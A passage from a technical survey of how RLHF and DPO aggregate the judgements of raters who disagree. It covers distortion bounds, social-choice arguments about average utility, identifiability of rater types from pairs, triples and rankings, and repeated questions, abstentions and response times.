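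Suppose one rater in 100 prefers B by 100 units and the rest are indifferent. The average favours B by 1 unit, and B wins 50.5% of comparisons. If instead one rater in 10,000 prefers B by 10,000 units, the average is the same but B wins only 50.005%. Distinguishing that from an even split takes about 400 million comparisons, up from about 40,000 in the first case. The preference can be made even rarer and stronger, and it could equally be for A, so no fixed number of comparisons is always enough to tell which response has the higher average.

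A developer who has enough judgements, and knows which came from the same person, can estimate how often one rater would choose A twice, given fresh noise each time. If all raters were alike in the original example, this would be 0.531 squared, or 28%. With the two groups it is 47%, because 60% of raters choose A nearly every time. The excess over 28% measures how much raters differ, and Shirali and colleagues use it to correct DPO's loss. The correction is approximate, and least accurate when raters' gaps are large.

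An exact answer is possible if every type of rater judges every pair. Take a panel of five that represents the population, with three raters who prefer A by 2 and two who prefer B by 5. Now look only at unanimous verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for each rater are the exponential of that rater's gap, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = 3 \times 2 - 2 \times 5 = -4.$$

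Dividing by five gives the average gap, −0.8, but such a panel is unanimous only about once in 590 attempts. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types of rater, any loss that trains the policy directly and converges to the right answer must discard every divided verdict. The theorem doesn't apply when developers fit a separate reward model for each type and average the results, an approach that uses all the data.

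The researchers tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. They kept sampling verdicts on each pair until the three types agreed, which would be expensive with people. A reward model trained on anonymous choices agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous verdicts agreed on 93.9%. Unanimous verdicts also raised agreement for policies trained with DPO, from 67.4% to 71.7%.

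### How much average utility can be lost?

The impossibility proof relies on a few people with enormous stakes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can be if stakes are limited. They assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and define the distortion of a training method as

$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best policy}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

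in the worst case, with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half of the possible average utility.

The answer depends on how reliably raters choose when the stakes are highest. Let $M$ be the log-odds with which a rater picks a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{M}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-M}}{1-e^{-M}}.$$

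For raters who make the wrong choice 1% of the time at the highest stakes, $M$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

This number is the ratio of two slopes of the logistic curve. A rater with the largest possible gap, 1, chooses their favourite 99% of the time, which is 49 percentage points above a coin flip. For small gaps, the probability rises by $M/4$, or about 115 percentage points, per unit of utility. Weak preferences therefore shift the vote 2.34 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest ones. To prove the bound, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority badly wants one response and everyone else mildly prefers all the others, with the groups sized so that every pair splits 50:50. The data then contain no information about which response the minority wants, although that response's average utility is 2.34 times that of any other.

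Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, regardless of which pairs raters compare or how close the policy must stay to the reference. RLHF does worse. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF's distortion for the same raters is between 2.34 and 5.5, and it grows at least in proportion to $M$ for large $M$. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in $M$.

The exponential case arises when raters mostly compare responses with a popular rival, C, that the reference policy almost never produces. The rewards of A and B then reflect how each does against C. The trained policy can't move far enough from the reference policy to produce C, so it has to choose between A and B, and the data provide little information for that choice. Developers who sample their comparisons from the reference policy avoid this mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion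 can be in that case. If the two responses in a pair are chosen together instead of independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

A method with a good worst-case guarantee can still get a particular case wrong. In the example with A and B, A wins 53% of comparisons, so Nash learning produces A every time and does no better than RLHF.

The distortion in that example also depends on where each group's utility scale has its zero. Let $M$ be 5, so that the minority's gap is 1 and the majority's is 0.4. If each group gives its less preferred response a utility of 0, the average utilities are 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B, and choosing A gives a distortion of 1.67. If the majority's utilities are instead 1 for A and 0.6 for B, the averages are 0.60 and 0.76, and the distortion is 1.27. Raters would make the same choices in both cases.

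### Is average utility the right target?

All these criticisms of RLHF treat average utility as the goal. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) defends adding up utilities with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if society's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

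Shirali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Choices determine each rater's utilities only up to an added constant. Adding constants never changes which response has the highest weighted sum, but it can change the result of other rules, such as picking the response that is best for the worst-off group. Suppose the majority prefers A, the minority prefers B, and each group initially gives its less preferred response a utility of 0. This rule then picks B if 1 is added to all of the majority's utilities, and A if 1 is added to all of the minority's.

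This argument limits what a developer can do with choices alone, but it doesn't show that protecting the worst-off is wrong. A developer can set the zero point another way. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's gain or loss relative to a policy that picks between two responses at random, and maximise total utility while limiting how much any person or group may lose. In the example, always producing B would cost each member of the majority 1 unit relative to a coin flip. If no one may lose more than 0.5, the policy can produce B at most 75% of the time.

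Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't specify the weights, and choosing them requires comparing utilities between people. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could settle such comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model doesn't settle them either. It measures each rater's utility in units of that rater's noise, so a rater with a gap of 5 may be choosing more carefully, not caring more. If the minority in the example has 40% as much noise as the majority, its gap of 5 is worth only 2 of the majority's units, and A's average utility is higher by 0.4. B has the higher average only if a minority unit is worth more than 0.6 of a majority unit.

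Still, people make rough comparisons like this all the time. Few would deny that a student who can't afford college without a grant has more at stake than one who finds the information tedious. Shirali and colleagues weight everyone equally because counting some people more than others would need a strong justification. They add that a policymaker might have one, such as reducing inequality, and they regard the choice of weights as a social and political question.

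Majority rule avoids the comparison by counting people instead of adding up their utilities. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that a model should give the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, and vary its answers if no such answer exists. Under this rule, A is the right response in the example, however much the minority dislikes it. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a policy that gives full weight to the intensity of preferences could end up serving whichever group has the most extreme ones. Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as a minimum requirement, and a policy that meets it can still be unfair to some of its users.

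## What feedback would show how raters differ?

Suppose that in one population, half the raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second population, all six possible orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both, so no number of anonymous pairwise comparisons can distinguish the populations. But if raters pick the best of all three, B never wins in the first population and wins a third of the time in the second. Suppose a developer wants to let users choose between two models. In the first population, one model that produces A and another that produces C would give every user their favourite, while in the second, any two responses would leave out the favourite of a third of users.

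### Why a third option helps

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies this problem for linear rewards. Each rater has their own weights $\beta$ on the features of a response and makes one anonymous choice. The developer wants to learn the distribution of $\beta$ across raters.

Pairs aren't always enough. If half the raters have weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$, a response wins with probability

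$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta \cdot z) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot z) = \tfrac12,$$

whatever $\beta$ and the feature difference $z$ are. But one choice among three responses from each rater is enough, given unlimited raters, by a theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 paper by Jeremy Fox and others. It makes four assumptions:

- Every rater follows Luce's formula, with a reward that is linear in known features.
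- The features of the responses vary in every direction, including by very small amounts.
- Raters' weights are independent of which responses they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough that the averages of the powers of $\beta$ determine its distribution.

A small example shows why the third response helps. Suppose one response contains jokes and is otherwise just as good as the plain ones, and let $t$ be what the jokes are worth to a rater. Against one plain response, the joking one wins with probability

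$$\sigma(t) = \frac12 + \frac{t}{4} - \frac{t^3}{48} + \dots$$

Against two plain responses, it wins with probability

$$\frac{e^t}{e^t+2} = \frac13 + \frac{2t}{9} + \frac{t^2}{27} - \frac{t^3}{81} + \dots$$

The developer sees the average of these expressions over all raters. To know how much raters differ, the developer needs the average of $t^2$, but can't learn it from pairs because the first expression has no even powers. The second has every power, including $t^2$.

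Suppose half the raters value the jokes at $t$ and half at $-t$. If $t$ is 2, the joking response wins 50% of pairs but 42.5% of choices among three, compared with 33.3% of those choices if nobody cared about jokes. A developer would need about 210 raters to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If $t is only 0.5, the share falls to 34.2%, and the developer would need about 22,000. When $t$ is small, the difference from 33.3% is roughly proportional to $t^2$, so the number of raters needed is roughly proportional to $1/t^4$.

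### Sorting raters into types

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a training method, EM-DPO, which assumes that raters belong to a fixed number of types. It trains one policy for each type by expectation-maximisation, which alternates two steps:

1. For each rater, calculate how probable each type is, given the rater's choices and the current policies.
2. Update each type's share of the raters, then retrain every type's policy with DPO. Each rater's choices count in proportion to the probability that the rater belongs to that type.

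If two types of rater are equally common and a rater's choices are four times as likely under the first type's policy as under the second's, those choices get a weight of 0.8 in training the first policy and 0.2 in training the second.

The researchers tested EM-DPO on phrases that describe personality traits. They simulated three types of rater, two with exactly opposite tastes. Each rater made one choice. The table shows how often the best policy for each type predicted that type's preferences.

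| Method | Type 1 | Type 2, the opposite of type 1 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO with pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO with choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| DPO with known types | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Choices among three responses helped with the two opposite types, as the theorem suggests, but not with the third type. Some of the gain may come simply from having more data, since a choice among three equally good responses provides a third more information than a comparison of two. Even with three options, EM-DPO performed far worse than DPO with known types. One choice provides little evidence of a rater's type, even when the choices of many raters together show how common each type is.

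In a second test, 1,500 simulated raters from four countries each answered 32 pairwise questions based on opinion surveys. EM-DPO predicted their preferences slightly better than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. The researchers then combined the policies into one designed to keep every group's loss small. Compared with having its own policy, the worst-off group lost 1.73 units of estimated reward under the combined policy and 3.18 under ordinary DPO.

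Pairwise comparisons can reveal even opposite types of rater if each rater judges many pairs. If one rater's comparisons cover every direction in feature space, that rater's log-odds determine their weights, just as they would for a single shared utility. But each rater must judge at least as many different pairs as there are features. The researchers also warn that expectation-maximisation can settle on a poor solution, depending on where it starts.

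### When pairs are enough

*On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict the result about pairs. It proves that pairs identify a population of two types, each following its own Bradley–Terry model, for almost all utilities and shares, provided the raters compare at least five responses in all possible pairs. With $N$ responses there are $2(N-1)$ unknown utility differences and one unknown share. Four responses give only six win rates for seven unknowns, while five responses give ten win rates for nine unknowns.

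Both results are correct, because "almost all" allows exceptions. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible parameters, like a line in a plane. They include every population of two exactly opposite types, which is the kind Chidambaram and colleagues use in their proof.

The choices of raters with opposite tastes cancel, because a rater with weights $\beta$ picks a response from a pair exactly as often as a rater with weights $-\beta$ rejects it. Pairwise comparisons can therefore show only how many more raters have a taste than have its opposite. Indifferent raters pick each response half the time, so they don't affect this difference. Suppose 60% of raters value jokes at 2 and 40% value them at −2. The joking response then wins 57.6% of comparisons, the same as if 20% valued jokes at 2 and 80% didn't care. A model that always jokes would bother 40% of users in the first population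 and none in the second.

*Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) describes the same cancellation in a general model of choices between two options. It rules this out by assuming that all tastes lie in one hemisphere, so that no taste appears together with its opposite. This would hold if every rater disliked factual errors, since a rater with exactly opposite tastes would like them. Choices between pairs would then be enough to identify the whole distribution of tastes, even with more than two types, as long as the features vary enough.

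Real raters probably share some such preference, so choices among three aren't strictly necessary. But learning about types from pairs may still be slow. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2020) shows that in a similar model of choices between two options, quantities such as the median taste aren't "regularly" identifiable, so in practice no standard estimate of them has an error that shrinks at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers only two types and gives no sample size. It also needs many comparisons among the same five responses, which preference datasets rarely contain.

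### How long do rankings have to be?

Rankings of three responses can still leave the types of rater undetermined if the responses have no known features. *MoPLEx* (2026), a paper on training language models for several types of rater, gives an example with two equally common types. In one population, the types rank four responses A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C. In the other, they rank them A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Any ranking of three or fewer responses is as common in one population as in the other. To tell the populations apart, the developer must know whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, and no set of three responses contains both pairs.

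Knowing the responses' features solves this problem, which is why the theorem about choices among three doesn't contradict the example. Suppose A differs from B only by containing jokes, and C differs from D only by being longer. The developer can show raters a long response with jokes next to two short ones without jokes. If each feature is worth 1 or −1 to every rater, and the same raters like both, the long response with jokes is worth 2 or −2, and raters choose it 42.5% of the time. If the raters who like jokes dislike length, the two values add to 0 and raters choose it only a third of the time.

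Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* that, without features, rankings of $2k-1$ or fewer responses can't identify every population of $k$ Plackett–Luce types. Rankings of four are enough for two types. If we again allow rare exceptions, longer rankings can identify more types. Rankings of six responses identify almost all populations of two types, rankings of eight do so for six types, and rankings of ten for 24.

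These limits matter to anyone interpreting the fitted types. Zhao and colleagues discuss an earlier study that used rankings of five candidates to find four voting blocs in an Irish election. Neither of their own guarantees covers that case, so a different set of blocs could fit the same ballots equally well.

Raters don't have to produce full rankings of four. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, prove that any of the following also identifies two types among four or more responses:

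- the top three responses in order
- the top two in order, plus pairwise comparisons
- the best response from sets of two, three and four.

The third format may suit developers best because raters only ever name a winner.

Less is known about how much data these methods need. If all raters share one utility, a developer can learn the weights of $N$ responses to a fixed accuracy from order $N \log N$ comparisons, provided each comparison can depend on earlier results, according to *Learning Multinomial Logits in $O(n \log n)$ time* (2026). For two equally common types of rater, *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) cites a method that needs about $6N$ queries on sets of two and three. But each query returns the choice probabilities for a whole set, and the number of individual choices needed to estimate them to within $\varepsilon$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

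### Asking the same rater twice

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three explanations for an even split among raters. Raters may hold firm but opposite preferences. They may all be torn and answer differently from one occasion to the next. Or they may have no preference and pick a response only because the form requires one. A developer might respond to the first by training different models for different users, to the second by averaging out the noise, and to the third by asking a clearer question. The paper proves, without assuming Luce's model, that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases.

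Asking some raters the same question twice reveals lasting disagreement. Record a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let $m$ be a rater's average answer over many imagined repetitions. Write $\mu$ for the average of $m$ across raters and $\tau$ for its variance. Two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ differ with probability $(1-\mathbb{E}[Y_1Y_2])/2$. If they come from different raters, the average product is $\mu^2$. If they come from the same rater, it is the average of $m^2$, which equals $\mu^2+\tau$. Therefore

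$$P(\text{two raters differ}) - P(\text{one rater gives two different answers}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

In the earlier population, 60% of raters prefer A by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer B by 5. Two different raters disagree about 50% of the time, but a rater who answers twice changes their answer only 13% of the time. The difference of 37 percentage points gives a $\tau$ of 0.73.

An option to abstain separates raters who have no preference from raters who are torn, because the share who use it estimates how many would otherwise be forced to choose. Repeated questions don't separate them, because both groups answer inconsistently. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain to tell all three explanations apart. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous choices picked the right response to disagreement at close to chance,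 while one that also used repeats and abstentions became reliable.

Doing this for individual pairs would take many judgements. If a developer sets thresholds for $\tau$ and the abstention rate, and the true values lie 0.2 away from them, the theorem implies that about 15,300 single judgements, 3,800 repeated ones and 240 with an option to abstain are enough to classify one pair correctly with 95% confidence. These numbers come from conservative general-purpose bounds, so fewer would probably do.

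Estimating an average over many pairs requires far fewer judgments of each pair. If one rater judges each of 1,000 pairs twice and another judges each pair once, the developer can estimate how much more often the two raters disagree with each other than the first rater disagrees with their own earlier judgment, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

The method assumes that only a rater's lasting tastes link their first and second answers. Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it will make disagreement look more lasting than it is. The option to abstain can also mislead if raters use it to skip difficult questions. $\tau$ measures any stable difference between raters, including differences in how they read the instructions as well as in their values.

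### Linking each rater's judgements

To learn whether the raters who like jokes also like long answers, the developer has to know which judgements came from the same person. Repeating a question doesn't show this. Shirali and colleagues note that raters' identities are often unavailable in practice. But attaching the same random number to all of a rater's judgements would be enough.

With this link, two pairwise questions per rater can be very informative. Suppose each rater compares a joking response with a plain one at two different prompts. If half the raters value jokes at 2 and half at −2, on average 79% of raters choose the joking response both times or neither time. If nobody cares about jokes, 50% do. About 20 raters are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 210 if each rater makes one choice among three. With values of 0.5 and −0.5, two pairwise questions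 require about 2,200 raters, compared with 22,000 for one choice among three.

Linked answers also distinguish the two populations in which the joking response won 57.6% of comparisons. Raters answer both questions the same way 79% of the time if 60% like jokes and 40% dislike them, but only 56% of the time if 20% like jokes and the rest are indifferent. Because the two questions are different, raters can't repeat an answer they remember.

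### Using response times

Response times could show how strongly raters feel. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a boundary and then decides, so strong preferences lead to fast decisions. If we match this model to the Bradley–Terry choice probabilities, a rater with a utility gap of 5 takes about half as long to decide, on average, as a rater with a gap of 2, while their choices differ much less.

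*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this model to estimate the average preference of anonymous raters who differ. Choices alone don't reliably reveal that average. The method assumes that all raters have the same boundary, meaning that they wait for the same amount of evidence before choosing. If one group decides more hastily than another, the developer could mistake its haste for strong feeling. According to the paper, standard datasets for training language models don't yet record response times, though recording them would take little effort.

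Kaufmann and colleagues' method, *ResponseRank*, avoids this assumption by sorting each rater's comparisons separately, which requires knowing which judgements came from the same rater. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. On the real judgements in MultiPref, response times didn't help. The researchers suspect this is because raters also had to grade and justify their preferences, which added to the recorded times.

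Agreement among raters was a better signal on MultiPref. When the researchers ranked comparisons by how many of the four raters agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose by three percentage points. But agreement is a good measure of preference strength only if raters share one utility. If two equal groups strongly want opposite responses, their votes split evenly and the method treats the preference as weak.

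### Larger sets can confuse disagreement with IIA failures

Choices among three responses reveal types of rater only if each rater obeys IIA, which can fail when there are more than two options. In the example with jokes, the developer infers that raters disagree because the joking response wins 42.5% of choices instead of a third. But the two plain responses resemble each other, so they may take choices mainly from each other even when a single rater is choosing. In a nested logit that groups them with $\lambda$ at about 0.44, the joking response also wins 42.5% of choices, although all raters share one utility and don't care about jokes. Full rankings have the same problem, since the joking response tends to come either first or last under both explanations.

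A developer can use linked pairwise comparisons to distinguish the two explanations, because a pair has no third response to draw choices away from either one. In the example, if each rater's noise is independent from one question to the next, raters answer two questions the same way more than half the time only if they have lasting disagreements. The developer could estimate the types from linked pairs, then show the same raters sets of three. If the estimated types don't predict those choices, even after allowing for sampling error and the order of the responses on the screen, individual raters' choices probably violate IIA.
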